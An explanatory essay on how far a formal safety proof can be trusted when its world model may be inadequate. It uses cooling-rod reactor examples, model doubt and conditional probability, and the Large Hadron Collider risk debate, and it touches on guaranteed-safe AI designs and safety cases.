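# How much confidence a safety proof deserves when its model of the world may be wrong

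## What a safety proof about a model establishes

A safety proof is a mathematical argument that a system, such as a flight controller or a railway signalling program, will never enter a state its designers have ruled out, or will do so only with some small stated probability. Such proofs belong to formal methods, the branch of computer science that treats programs and machines as mathematical objects and derives their properties by logic. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) lists ground robots, railway systems and ACAS X, the next-generation collision avoidance system for aircraft, among the applications that engineers have verified with one formal methods tool.

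A proof is attractive because it covers every case that the mathematics describes, whereas a test covers only the cases someone tried. For the most demanding systems, testing alone is impractical. Modern airliners need a catastrophic failure rate no worse than about one in a billion per hour, and *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) estimates that showing this by testing, without any other information, would take around 115,000 years.

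But the mathematics describes a model of the system and its surroundings, and the model may be wrong. Platzer illustrates this with a proof that an idealised bouncing ball never rises above its starting height. If someone renames the file from "bouncing-ball" to "car" and reruns the proof, it will still succeed, but it won't make any car safer. Such a proof is *model-relative*, meaning that it shows the system meets its specification if the world behaves as the model describes. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) likewise states that all its results hold in the ideal model and apply to reality only as far as the model describes it well.

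### World model, specification and verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a family of AI system designs that would each carry a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system affects the outside world. The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a checkable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

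Their definition allows guarantees of different strength. The strongest is a formal proof that the system will always meet the specification, whatever its inputs. A sound upper bound on the probability of a violation also counts, and where neither is available, they accept an estimate of such a bound that converges with more computing time. They also say that the specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, and that the world model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification, if feasible by overestimating the range of possible outcomes. The model can omit details that don't bear on the specification, such as the colour of the control room in a model of a reactor.

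Without a world model, a verifier can only check relations between a system's inputs and outputs. It can check, for instance, that a controller sends a certain signal whenever the thermometer reads 548 degrees, but not that the reactor then stays cool. Software engineers have long made this distinction. In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, Jackson separates the condition that people want to hold in the environment from the machine behaviour that suffices to bring it about. Showing that the behaviour will bring about the condition requires facts about the environment.

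In the formal definition, a policy π is a rule that picks actions based on past observations. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set rather than a single distribution because some things, such as what a bystander will do, can't be given a definite probability. This is known as Knightian uncertainty, and one way to handle it is to require the proof to hold for every distribution in the set. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair (π, m), the verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result is in a permissible range.

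Both π and m are mathematical objects, and the actual world is not an input to the verifier. A flawless verifier can therefore produce a number that is exactly right for π and m even when m poorly describes the environment where the system will run.

### A reactor with one cooling rod

Kapur, Zhan and Zhao (2013), in *Synthesizing Switching Controllers for Hybrid Systems by Continuous Invariant Generation*, work through an example small enough to take apart. A reactor core heats up by itself. A controller slides a cooling rod into the core to bring the temperature down and pulls it out again to let the temperature recover. Write x for the temperature and p for the fraction of the rod that is inside. The world model is then, in essence, one equation for the rate at which the temperature changes:

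rate of change of x = x/10 − 6p − 50

The specification is that x stays between 510 and 550 degrees. With the rod fully out, a core at 550 degrees gains 5 degrees per unit of time, and with the rod fully in it loses 1. The rod needs one unit of time to travel its whole length, so the core goes on heating for a while after the controller has given the order. At 550 degrees the heating stops only once five sixths of the rod is inside. The controller therefore has to act before the limit, and the calculation shows how long before: the rod must start moving by the time the core reaches about 547.92 degrees. (An earlier analysis, which solved the equation outright, gave 547.97, so the newer method is very slightly cautious.)

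To prove that this controller works, Kapur and colleagues look for what they call a continuous invariant. This is a region of states, combinations of x and p, that lies wholly within the limits and that the system cannot leave except by switching properly to the next phase of its cycle. Roughly, they show, without simulating anything, that the motion at the region's edge never points outward. If the core starts inside the region, it stays within the limits forever, in all of infinitely many possible histories.

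The argument assumes that the core heats and cools at the rate the equation gives, that the rod moves when the controller commands it and takes one unit of time to do so, that the thermometer reading is the temperature of the core, and that the core starts inside the region. The mathematics shows that *if* all this holds, the temperature never passes 550 degrees. That result is useful only if nobody gets hurt below 550 degrees, which is another claim about the world. In the logic that Platzer describes, such theorems have the form P → [α]Q, which means "if P is true at the start, then Q is true after every run of α". Here α is the modelled system, including the equation. The theorem is the whole conditional, so proving it does not establish that any real reactor matches α.

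If the real rod is stiff and needs two units of time instead of one, the same equation takes the core from 547.92 degrees to a little over 552. Every step of the proof is still correct, but its assumption about the rod is false.

Writing a safety proof requires someone to state its assumptions explicitly, which helps a good deal. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) describes a controller that sets a flow of coolant and then sleeps until its next check. The model specifies the longest time T the controller may sleep and the starting conditions, including that enough time and discharge capacity remain to absorb the required heat. An engineer can use that list to check whether the real controller at the plant ever sleeps longer than T.

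Rushby (2013), in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, divides doubts about a safety case into logic doubt, which concerns the reasoning, and epistemic doubt, which concerns our knowledge of the system and its place in the world. He thinks computers can largely eliminate logic doubt. Platzer's account gives this some support, because the soundness of the theorem prover it describes depends on a core of under 2,000 lines of code, few enough for people to examine closely. Some logic doubt remains, though. Kapur and colleagues warn that numerical error can lead the faster, numerical versions of their method to produce unsafe controllers, so they rechecked those results symbolically. Still, the premises are usually the larger worry, because formal verification generally takes them as given. Rushby's example is a computer-checked version of the ontological argument for God's existence, which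 is formally correct but rests on premises that most readers will want to re-examine.

Checking a model of a physical system requires observing the system itself. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) argues that only measurements taken during operation can show whether a model faithfully represents the environment and the actuators.

### Proofs that harm is impossible and proofs that it is improbable

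The reactor proof rules out overheating entirely, but some models only allow a proof that bounds the probability of failure. *Formal modeling and performance evaluation for hybrid systems* (2020) describes a reactor with two rods, in which the controller sends a message to one of them when the core reaches 550 degrees. A message to the second rod arrives with probability 4/5. If it is lost, the core keeps heating and the reactor has to shut down. If a controller uses the second rod, no proof can show that a shutdown never happens, because the model allows the message to be lost. A proof can still show that the probability of losing any single message is at most 1/5.

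The *proof bound*, written ε, is the probability of harm that a proof allows. A proof that harm is impossible has ε = 0. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10. Level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure, with a bound of zero as a special case. Level 10 also requires a proof concise enough for people to read and check.

For a fixed model, a bound of ε = 0 is better than ε = 1/5, but the comparison means much less across models. Removing message loss from the two-rod model may well reduce the bound to zero, though the radio link in the plant is as bad as before. Probabilistic models also add premises of their own, such as the figure of 4/5, which is a claim about the real radio link. If the controller had time to send its message three times, one might prove a bound of 1/125, but only by assuming that the losses are independent,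 and whatever blocks the first message may well block the next two.

For complicated systems, the realistic aim is often to prove a bound above zero on the probability of failure. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) calls probabilistic guarantees more feasible for such systems and better suited to an uncertain environment, though hard to combine with traditional verification of the surrounding software. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as offering a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions", but adds that current methods cannot yet give strong assurances about the behaviour of frontier AI systems. Mathematics can provide the 100% guarantee once the assumptions are specified, but those assumptions may be wrong.

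### Confidence, doubt and conditional probability

"Probability" has two meanings here. The 4/5 in the two-rod reactor is a chance in the world, meaning that if many messages are sent, about a fifth of them will get lost. The speed of the rod in the first reactor is not a matter of chance, but an engineer who has not timed it may be unsure whether it takes one unit of time or two. If she is 95% confident that it takes one unit, the 95% measures her degree of belief. She regards the claim as about as safe a bet as drawing a white ball from an urn that holds 95 white balls and 5 black ones.

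Her *confidence* in a claim is her probability that it is true, and her *doubt* is one minus that, here 5%. Timing the rod could raise her confidence to 99% without changing the rod. Someone would have to repair the link to change its 4/5 chance of delivering a message. Assessments often include both chance and uncertainty. Bloomfield and Rushby, for example, use both a required failure rate of one in a billion per hour, which is a chance, and an assessor's 95% confidence that the software contains no critical faults. People can also be uncertain about a chance, such as whether the link delivers four messages in five or only three.

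The remaining tool is conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. Suppose a manufacturer has delivered 1,000 rod drives, of which 50 have a worn bearing. Within a year 20 of the worn drives stick, and so do 5 of the 950 sound ones. The probability that a drive sticks is 25 in 1,000, or 2.5%. The probability that it sticks *given that its bearing is worn* is 20 in 50, or 40%. In symbols,

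P(sticks | worn) = P(sticks and worn) / P(worn) = 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4

The order matters. Given that a drive has stuck, the probability that its bearing was worn is 20 in 25, or 80%.

A model-relative proof shows that the probability of harm is at most ε, given that the model is *adequate*, meaning accurate enough in the respects that the proof uses. It does not establish the probability that the model is adequate, or the probability of harm if it is not.

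In industries that certify dangerous machinery, developers have to deal with these missing numbers in an *assurance case*, called a safety case when the property at stake is safety. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) quotes the standard for one common notation, which defines an assurance case as a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that a system will operate as intended "for a defined application in a defined environment". The argument starts with a top claim, such as "the core will not overheat in service", and breaks it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence or on an openly declared assumption. A formal proof enters near the bottom, as evidence for one claim among many, and other parts of the case have to justify the premises that the proof assumes. Independent assessors then review the case and decide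 whether to accept the system. The practice has begun to reach AI as well, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies one of its more developed methods to the most capable AI models. An assurance case should give justifiable confidence in its top claim, and *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) remarks that it is natural to ask how much.

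An assessor might have a correct proof for the reactor with ε = 0, and be 95% confident that the equation, the rod and the thermometer match the model closely enough. Given the proof, how probable is it that the real core overheats?

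## When a model is adequate for a proof

The assessor's 95% has to be the probability of some definite event other than "the model is true." The reactor equation gives the whole core a single temperature, but a real core is hotter in some places than others, and no real rod moves at a perfectly steady speed. The assessor knows this before she looks at any evidence, so her probability that the model is true should be close to zero. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) starts from the more general premise that no model of a computer-controlled physical system is completely accurate. If a proof needed a true model, then no proof about a physical system would be worth anything.

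Requiring a model to be correct is too strict, because false models often work. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) discuss how far to trust calculations that give a catastrophe a tiny probability. They ask instead whether the underlying model is *adequate*, meaning that it can predict the relevant features of the system at the required precision. Newtonian mechanics is adequate in many situations but not for calculating electron orbitals. A climate model that gets only the global temperature right can answer some questions, but not how future generations will fare, which depends on local temperature and rainfall.

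The philosopher Wendy Parker (2024), in *Model Evaluation*, calls this standard fitness for purpose and contrasts it with others, such as accurate and comprehensive representation. On this view, which Parker has defended, an evaluator has to consider the model, the thing it represents, and how people use it. The reactor equation might be adequate for a controller that reads the thermometer continuously but useless for one that reads it every hour, though the core is the same.

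### Covering what the real system can do

A model is adequate for a proof that harm is impossible if it allows every behaviour of the real system that bears on the specification. If the proof then shows that no behaviour the model allows violates the specification, no real behaviour does either.

The definition of an adequate model has to concern what the proof assumes about the world. The conclusion follows if that assumption holds, though it may still be true by luck if the assumption is false. If a model counted as adequate whenever the proved conclusion turned out to be true, doubt about the model would just be the probability that the system violates its specification, which is the number the assessor set out to find.

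A model can fit data well without being adequate in this sense. Engineers usually fit models by minimising the average prediction error, but as Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, a small average error does not limit how far the system can stray from the model. They therefore keep the original equation and add allowances for disturbance and error until the model covers every measured run. In one of their simulations, the pendulum is 5% longer than in the equation. They leave the length uncorrected and use wider allowances to cover the resulting error.

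A model that allows every conceivable behaviour is certain to be adequate, but nobody can prove anything useful with it. Lützow and colleagues therefore look for the smallest allowances that still cover the data.

What counts as a behaviour depends on the specification. Suppose a pendulum at rest gets one random nudge, then reads either +1 at both of the next two measurements or −1 at both. A model in which the pendulum always changes sides between the two measurements still covers every reading the real pendulum can give at each moment, because it allows both +1 and −1 each time. That is enough to prove that the reading never exceeds 1. But one could also use this model to prove that the pendulum never stays on the same side, which is false. Lützow and colleagues call the moment-by-moment requirement reachset conformance. Specifications about the order of events need trace conformance, which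 requires the model to be able to reproduce each whole sequence of measurements. Simulation conformance is stricter still and also covers the system's internal state.

### Three errors about one rod

The reactor model's assumption about the rod's speed can be false in several ways, and some matter much more than others. This example uses only the upper limit of 550 degrees, with a controller that starts the rod at 547.92 degrees.

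Suppose the real rod is faster and needs only 0.8 units. The core then peaks at about 549.5 degrees instead of 549.9. The assumption is false, but the core never reaches a temperature that the model rules out, so the model is adequate and the proof's conclusion holds. If the specification instead limited the rod's speed to protect its bearings, the same error would make the model inadequate.

The stiff rod that needs two units lets the core reach about 552 degrees. The model is inadequate because it rules that temperature out, but this need not harm anyone. The designers may have chosen 550 because the surrounding metal weakens at 560, in which case the core's temperature peaks almost eight degrees below the point where the metal weakens.

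If the rod jams halfway, it removes only 3 degrees per unit of time from a core that is gaining nearly 5, so the core keeps heating, and it heats faster as it gets hotter. The controller has no other way to cool the core, which passes 560 degrees a little over four units of time after the jam.

The slow rod and the jammed rod both make the model inadequate under the definition, but only the jammed rod is dangerous. The probability of harm given an inadequate model, h, therefore needs a separate estimate.

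Errors can also cancel. If the thermometer used with the two-unit rod reads five degrees too high near the top of its range, the controller starts the rod when the core is actually at about 543 degrees, and the temperature peaks near 546. The model is wrong about both the rod and the thermometer, yet it is adequate for the upper limit. Recalibrating the thermometer would remove one of the model's two errors and make the model inadequate for that limit.

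### Adequacy when the proof bounds a probability

A probabilistic model usually gives violations some probability, so covering every real behaviour is not enough. Such a model is adequate if the real probability of a violation is no higher than the bound the proof derives from the model.

In the two-rod reactor example, the bound on the probability of losing a message is 1/5. If the real radio link loses one message in ten, the model is wrong on the safe side, and the bound still holds. If it loses one in four, the model is inadequate, but only slightly, because the real probability exceeds the bound by 1/20. So with a proof of this kind, h may be only a little above ε.

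A model can also contain the right number and still be badly inadequate. The bound of 1/125 for three attempts, for example, assumes that losses are independent. Suppose the link does lose one message in five, but half of those losses come from an obstruction that blocks all three attempts. Then the chance of losing all three is about 1 in 10, roughly twelve times the bound. Measuring only the loss rate for single messages would not reveal the error, because that rate matches the model.

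### Wrong once and for all, or wrong some of the time

A 5% doubt about the rod could mean two things. The engineer may not know which drive the manufacturer fitted, and think there is a 5% chance it is the slow one. In that case, either every insertion is slow or none is. Or she may know the drive is sound but that its grease stiffens at random, slowing 5% of insertions.

The probability of overshooting 550 degrees on a single insertion is 5% in both cases. Over 100 insertions, the probability of at least one overshoot is still 5% if the uncertainty is about which drive is installed, but more than 99% if the cause is stiffening grease and the insertions are independent. Timing the rod once would show which drive is installed, but one good insertion gives very little evidence about the grease.

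Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for errors that occur some of the time. If the world model is wrong with probability at most r at each step, a system with a proof should meet its specification over n steps with probability at least (1 − r)ⁿ. For r = 0.001 and a thousand steps, that is about 37%. The formula doesn't apply when the 0.1% doubt is about a single fact about the machine that stays true or false for the whole run. In that case, the probability that the model is adequate stays at 99.9% however many steps the system runs.

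Assessments based on data often give both a probability that the model covers a new run and a confidence in that claim, and the two are easy to confuse. In the pendulum example of Lützow and colleagues, 500 measured runs support the claim that the fitted model covers a new run with probability at least 95%, with confidence above 1 − 10⁻⁶. The model may still fail on the next run with a probability of up to 5%, which is 50,000 times larger than the one in a million that a reader might mistake for the doubt about the model. Lowering the permitted failure rate to 2% at the same confidence takes about 1,160 runs.

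All these figures depend on the assumption that the measured runs and the new run are independent draws from the same distribution. If engineers pick the measured runs to work the machine especially hard, the guarantee applies only to runs picked that way, not to those in service. Lützow and colleagues tested their bounds in simulations where the assumption holds by construction. Of 2,400 fitted models, 5 fell short of the coverage promised at 99% confidence, when up to 24 would have been acceptable. These results are good evidence for the mathematics, but they don't indicate whether a particular plant will operate under the conditions in which it was measured. If the conditions differ, the figures may be wrong for every run.

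Model doubt, δ, is therefore a probability about a stated period of use, such as one insertion or ten years of service. Uncertainty about a fixed fact counts once toward δ, however long the period. To include a failure rate per situation, an assessor has to state how many situations the period contains, because the rate adds more to δ as that number grows. If she writes only "δ = 5%", readers can't work out the risk over a year, because they don't know whether the 5% is uncertainty about a fixed fact or a failure rate per situation.

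### Why many models do not remove the problem

A proof may not have to rely on a single model. Dalrymple and colleagues allow guarantees relative to a probability distribution over many world models, and they argue that the strength of a guarantee will then reflect how reliable the world model is. To compute such a distribution with Bayesian statistics, an analyst lists candidate models, gives each a starting weight, multiplies each weight by the probability of the observed data under that model, and rescales the results to add up to one.

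Suppose the list has two models with equal starting weights. In one, the rod always takes one unit of time to insert, and in the other it always takes two. An engineer times the rod six times, and each timing is ten times as probable under the one-unit model, so that model's weight rises to 0.999999. But suppose the real rod takes one unit and jams once in a thousand insertions. Neither model includes jams, so the weights contain no information about them. The high weight means only that the one-unit model fits the timings much better than the two-unit model, because the weights add up to one whatever models are on the list.

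Statisticians have standard terms, from Bernardo and Smith, for whether a list of models includes the truth. In a *closed* problem, as *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) explains, one of the listed models is the true process, though nobody knows which. In an *open* problem, the truth is not on the list, and nobody can write it down because it is too difficult or they lack the time or expertise. The boundary between the open class and an intermediate class, "complete", is not entirely settled, according to *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024). *Bayesian model selection in the M-open setting* (2020) says the closed assumption is often strongly unrealistic in practice.

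Weighted averaging suits closed problems, where one of the listed models is true. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) explains that when none of them is true, the weights eventually concentrate on the listed model closest to the truth. Closeness is averaged over the data, so that model can be very accurate on 999 insertions and wrong about the one that matters. In the rod example, more timings would probably just make the engineer more confident in the one-unit model, at least until the first jam.

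*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) acknowledges a perceived logical tension in assigning probabilities to models known to be false, but also quotes the view that when all the models are wrong, an average can predict better than any single one. That helps a forecaster, who wants small errors overall. But an impossibility proof needs the models being averaged to cover everything the real system can do, and better predictions do not establish that they do.

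An obvious repair is to add an entry for "none of the above", but this entry makes no predictions. It therefore gives no probability of the data with which to update its weight, and no probability of harm. The analyst has to supply both numbers another way. If the proof covers every model on the list, they are roughly δ and h.

### Wrong specifications and faulty checkers

Two other faults can undermine a proof even when the model is adequate. First, the specification may be wrong. The core might stay below 550 degrees, as proved, while a pipe bursts at 545 because nobody wrote down a limit for the pipe. Second, the proof checker may be faulty and accept an argument with a gap, in which case the core might be able to reach 551 degrees even in the model. Faults of this kind can stay hidden for a long time. Ord and colleagues mention a bug in a search routine in the standard Java libraries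 that appeared only with very large lists and went unnoticed for nine years.

These faults need different remedies, since timing the rod won't reveal a missing limit on the pipe, and a second proof checker won't reveal a slow rod. Their probabilities, however, combine in the same way. Ord and colleagues split the soundness of a scientific argument into an adequate theory, an adequate model and correct calculations, and multiply the probabilities, taking the model's given that the theory is adequate. For a safety proof, the corresponding product is

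P(all sound) = P(specification right) × P(model adequate | specification right) × P(proof valid)

The last factor stands alone because Ord and colleagues treat calculation errors as independent of the rest. With 98% for the specification, 95% for the model and 99.9% for the proof, the product is about 93%, which leaves a doubt of about 7.0%. Adding the separate doubts of 2%, 5% and 0.1% gives 7.1%. Even if the faults are not independent, the total doubt can't exceed the sum of their individual probabilities, so an assessor can add the doubts about the specification and the checker to δ without understating the total.

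## Combining the proof with doubt about the model

Harm can come about in two ways. Either the model is adequate and the system runs into the small probability of harm that the proof allows, or the model is inadequate and something happens that the proof did not cover. These cases exclude each other and leave nothing out, so the total probability of harm is their sum:

P(harm) = P(harm and adequate) + P(harm and inadequate)

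By the definition of conditional probability, each term equals the probability of that case times the probability of harm given that case. This is the law of total probability. With a model doubt of δ, a proof bound of ε and a probability h of harm if the model is inadequate, it gives

P(harm) = (1 − δ)ε + δh

For given δ and h, the formula gives an upper limit, because ε is an upper bound and the real probability may be lower. All the terms have to cover the same period, such as a year of operation, and reflect what the assessor believes after learning that the proof succeeded.

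The reactor assessor has a proof with ε = 0 and a 5% doubt about the model. Suppose harm means that the core passes 560 degrees. Suppose also that four fifths of her doubt concerns the slow rod, which never takes the core that far, and one fifth concerns the jammed rod, which does. Then h is 20%, and she should give harm a probability of 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%, even though her proof that the core can't overheat is correct. If she adds her doubts about the specification and the proof checker, δ rises to 7.1%, and with the same h the probability of harm is about 1.4%.

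A guarantee can itself contain a sum of this kind. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) proposes a formal proof for every scenario in a chosen region and a statistical bound on the risk from scenarios outside it. Adding the two parts requires a model of how often each scenario arises, and that model may also be wrong. The whole sum therefore serves as ε, and δ must still cover doubt about the scenario model.

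### How a flawed argument adds to a small risk

Ord and colleagues apply the same law to any scientific argument that a catastrophe is unlikely. They write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, with ¬A meaning that it is unsound:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

A report's figure of one in a billion is only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, because it leaves out the possibility that the argument is mistaken. Suppose the argument looks very solid, with a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand even if it is flawed. Then P(X) is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the probability that the argument had been flawed would be about 99.9%. Even if the report's conclusion is that the catastrophe is impossible,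 so that P(X | A) is zero, P(X) can still be well above zero.

The correction matters only when the calculated probability is very low and the stakes are high. Adding 0.001 percentage points doubles a risk of 0.001% but raises a risk of 10% only to 10.001%. Ord and colleagues say that an additional one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths deserves further thought, but the same added chance of a house fire does not.

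Ord and colleagues accept that, for arbitrary risks, a flaw in the argument could just as well mean that the risk is lower than calculated as higher. But when the calculated probability is one in a billion, practically any other value is higher. More doubt therefore raises the total whenever h is greater than ε.

Risk analysts usually divide their uncertainty into model uncertainty, about which equations to use, and parameter uncertainty, about which numbers to put into them. Ord and colleagues find this division too crude because it leaves out mistakes in the calculation and failures of the background theory. They instead distinguish between theory, model and calculation, which covers both. To estimate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer takes a theory of gravity, builds a model from it and then calculates. The asteroid's position, speed and mass are parameters. But the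 astronomer also has to decide whether to include the other planets and whether the asteroid's inner structure matters, and choosing the parameters more carefully won't correct a bad decision about either.

Their historical examples show how these failures differ. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. The fallout killed a fisherman. Physicists already understood the relevant theory, so this was a failure of the model. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed at the level of theory, because nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which heats the Earth from inside. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

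This division shows which doubts a better safety proof can cover. If engineers start the rod early enough to prove the core safe for every insertion time from 0.8 to 2 units, uncertainty about this parameter within that range no longer contributes to δ, because the world model now includes it. They can't do the same for a mechanism nobody has thought of, as was the case with lithium-7 in 1954.

*SafeCommit* (2026), a method for certifying when an AI agent may act, makes a similar distinction. The certificate covers a set of plausible worlds, and the risk bound has a separate term for the possibility that the set omits a world that matters for safety. If the method certifies an unsafe action even though the set included the true world, the fault lies in the rule that decides which actions are safe in which worlds. If the set omitted the true world, the fault lies in how the set was built.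 *SafeCommit* recommends separating these faults instead of blaming every failure on general model uncertainty, because they need different repairs.

### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues tested their argument on particle accelerators, particularly the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN. Critics feared that collisions might produce a black hole that consumes the Earth, a clump of "strange matter" that converts ordinary matter into more of itself, or a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that expands at the speed of light. The main reassurance is that cosmic rays have caused a vast number of similar collisions, many at much higher energies, without destroying the Moon or the stars we can see.

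An influential 1999 analysis used cosmic rays to bound the probability of a strange-matter disaster at less than 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of RHIC operation. The argument has about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues point out that if each step had only a 10⁻⁴ chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which they say would easily overshadow the estimate. That conclusion is slightly hasty, because the estimate should be compared with δh, which could still be tiny if h is small enough. But h would have to be below about 7 × 10⁻⁷ to bring δh under 2 × 10⁻⁹, and a claim that strong would need its own argument.

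The cosmic-ray argument turned out to have a gap. In 2005 Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that if such collisions did destroy planets, observers would exist only on planets that had escaped so far, and would see much the same evidence as we do. By then RHIC had already run for five years on the basis of the flawed report. Their corrected analysis gave a bound of 10⁻¹² per year, lower than the original. The case supports Ord and colleagues' point that experts can easily miss a flaw, but the reassuring conclusion survived even though the original argument for it was unsound.

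The 2008 safety analysis of black holes at the LHC concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever" but gave no probability, so Ord and colleagues worked backwards from the risk that people might accept. The destruction of the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people. If society would tolerate at most an expected 1,000 deaths, then P(X) has to be below 1,000 / 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The product δh can't be larger than P(X), so it has to be below that figure too. Ord and colleagues think it would be very bold to put δ much below 10⁻³ for this argument, but they grant 10⁻⁴ for the sake of discussion. Then h has to be below 0.15%. They stress that the numbers are illustrative and that few people would claim to have much idea what h is here, so anyone who relies on such a low value should give a reason for it.

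The *Journal of Risk Research* published the paper in 2010, and a summary from Ord and colleagues' university says it concludes that the LHC's risks are larger than the official estimates. The argument supports this in the sense that any positive δh is larger than practically zero, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) puts the chance that the safety assessment is flawed at something like one in 10 or one in 100, then says that this chance makes up most of the total ceiling on the risk. The ceiling is correct because h can't be more than 1, but it would be far too high as an estimate of the risk unless a flaw in the assessment made disaster nearly certain.

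Crease (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, complains that people who invoke unknown unknowns to get particle colliders closed do science a disservice. The complaint is fair against anyone who names a possible flaw and lets the reader assume the worst about h. Ord and colleagues ask for an argument about δ and h rather than a ban, so it doesn't apply to them. They also consider whether their reasoning would prohibit dropping a pencil, because nobody can completely rule out that this would destroy the world. They answer that no plausible mechanism exists, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, and the two risks cancel. The collider differs because physicists had described possible mechanisms for a disaster, though a possible mechanism alone isn't enough to determine h.

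### A worked example

Most systems are less exotic, and a proof about them can do a lot of good even with substantial doubt about the model. Suppose a plant without a safety proof has a 1% risk of a serious accident each year. Engineers then prove that the risk is at most ε = 10⁻⁶ per year if their model is adequate. They put the model doubt at δ = 1%, and the probability of an accident if the model is inadequate at h = 1%, so in that case the plant is exactly as risky as it would have been without the proof. Then

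P(harm) = 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁴

Among a million such plants, the model is inadequate for about 10,000, and 100 of these have an accident during the year. Of the remaining 990,000, about one has an accident. That makes 101 accidents, compared with 10,000 without the proofs. The risk per plant is about a hundred times the proof bound, but about a hundredth of what it would be without a proof.

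Changing one input at a time gives the following results:

| Case | ε per year | δ | h | P(harm) per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10⁻⁶ | 1% | 1% | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Tighter proof bound | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 1% | 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Model doubt halved | 10⁻⁶ | 0.5% | 1% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Harm half as likely if the model is inadequate | 10⁻⁶ | 1% | 0.5% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Harm certain if the model is inadequate | 10⁻⁶ | 1% | 100% | 1.0 × 10⁻² |

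Making the proof bound a thousand times tighter removes only about one of the 101 accidents among the imagined million plants. Halving the model doubt removes about 50. In the last row, every plant with an inadequate model has an accident, perhaps because the operators removed other safeguards when they saw the proof. This brings the risk back to about 1% and cancels the gain from the proof.

### When doubt swamps the proof

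The two terms of the formula are equal when (1 − δ)ε = δh, so the crossover is at ε = δh / (1 − δ), which is very nearly δh when δ is small. The proof bound accounts for most of the risk when ε is far above δh, while nearly all the risk comes from the chance that the model is inadequate when ε is far below it.

In the example, the crossover is at about 10⁻⁴. Suppose the engineers start with a bound of 10⁻³ and tighten it tenfold at a time, with δ and h fixed at 1%. Going from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ cuts the total risk by a factor of about 5.5. The next step, to 10⁻⁵, cuts it by a factor of 1.8. The step to 10⁻⁶ lowers it by another 8%, and all further improvements together, including a proof that harm is impossible, can lower it by only about 1% more.

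When a proof gives only a weak bound, doubt about the model adds little to the total risk. The proof for the two-rod reactor allowed a probability of up to 1/5 that a message gets lost. With a model doubt of 1%, the total is at most about 21%, even if an inadequate model made that loss certain. Someone who wants to reduce that figure should start with the radio link.

Doubt about the model also limits how much a proof can reduce risk. If the risk without the proof is r, the proof divides it by r / ((1 − δ)ε + δh), which can't exceed r / (δh), however small ε is. When h equals r, as in the example, this limit is 1/δ, so a model doubt of 10% allows at most a tenfold reduction, and a doubt of 1% at most a hundredfold. When h is greater than r, the limit is lower. With r = 1%, δ = 1% and h = 1, it is 1, so the proof can't reduce the risk at all.

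The same formula gives the total's sensitivity to each input. Raising ε by a small amount raises the total by 1 − δ times that amount. For δ the multiplier is h − ε, and for h it is δ. Proportional changes are more useful for comparing the inputs, because ε has by far the largest multiplier, 0.99, but is itself only a millionth. In the example, lowering ε by a tenth lowers the total by about 0.1%, whereas lowering either δ or h by a tenth lowers it by 9.9%. In *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025) use this kind of analysis on whole safety cases to find the claims where more confidence would most increase confidence in the top claim.

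A tighter bound can even raise the total if it comes from a simpler model. Suppose the engineers could prove that harm is impossible, but only by leaving out a rare fault that they aren't sure they can ignore. With ε = 0 and h still at 1%, the total is 0.01 × δ. If the simplification raises δ from 1% to 1.1%, the total goes up from 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. The two totals are equal at δ = 1.01%, so the impossibility proof is better only if the simplification raises δ by less than 0.01 percentage points.

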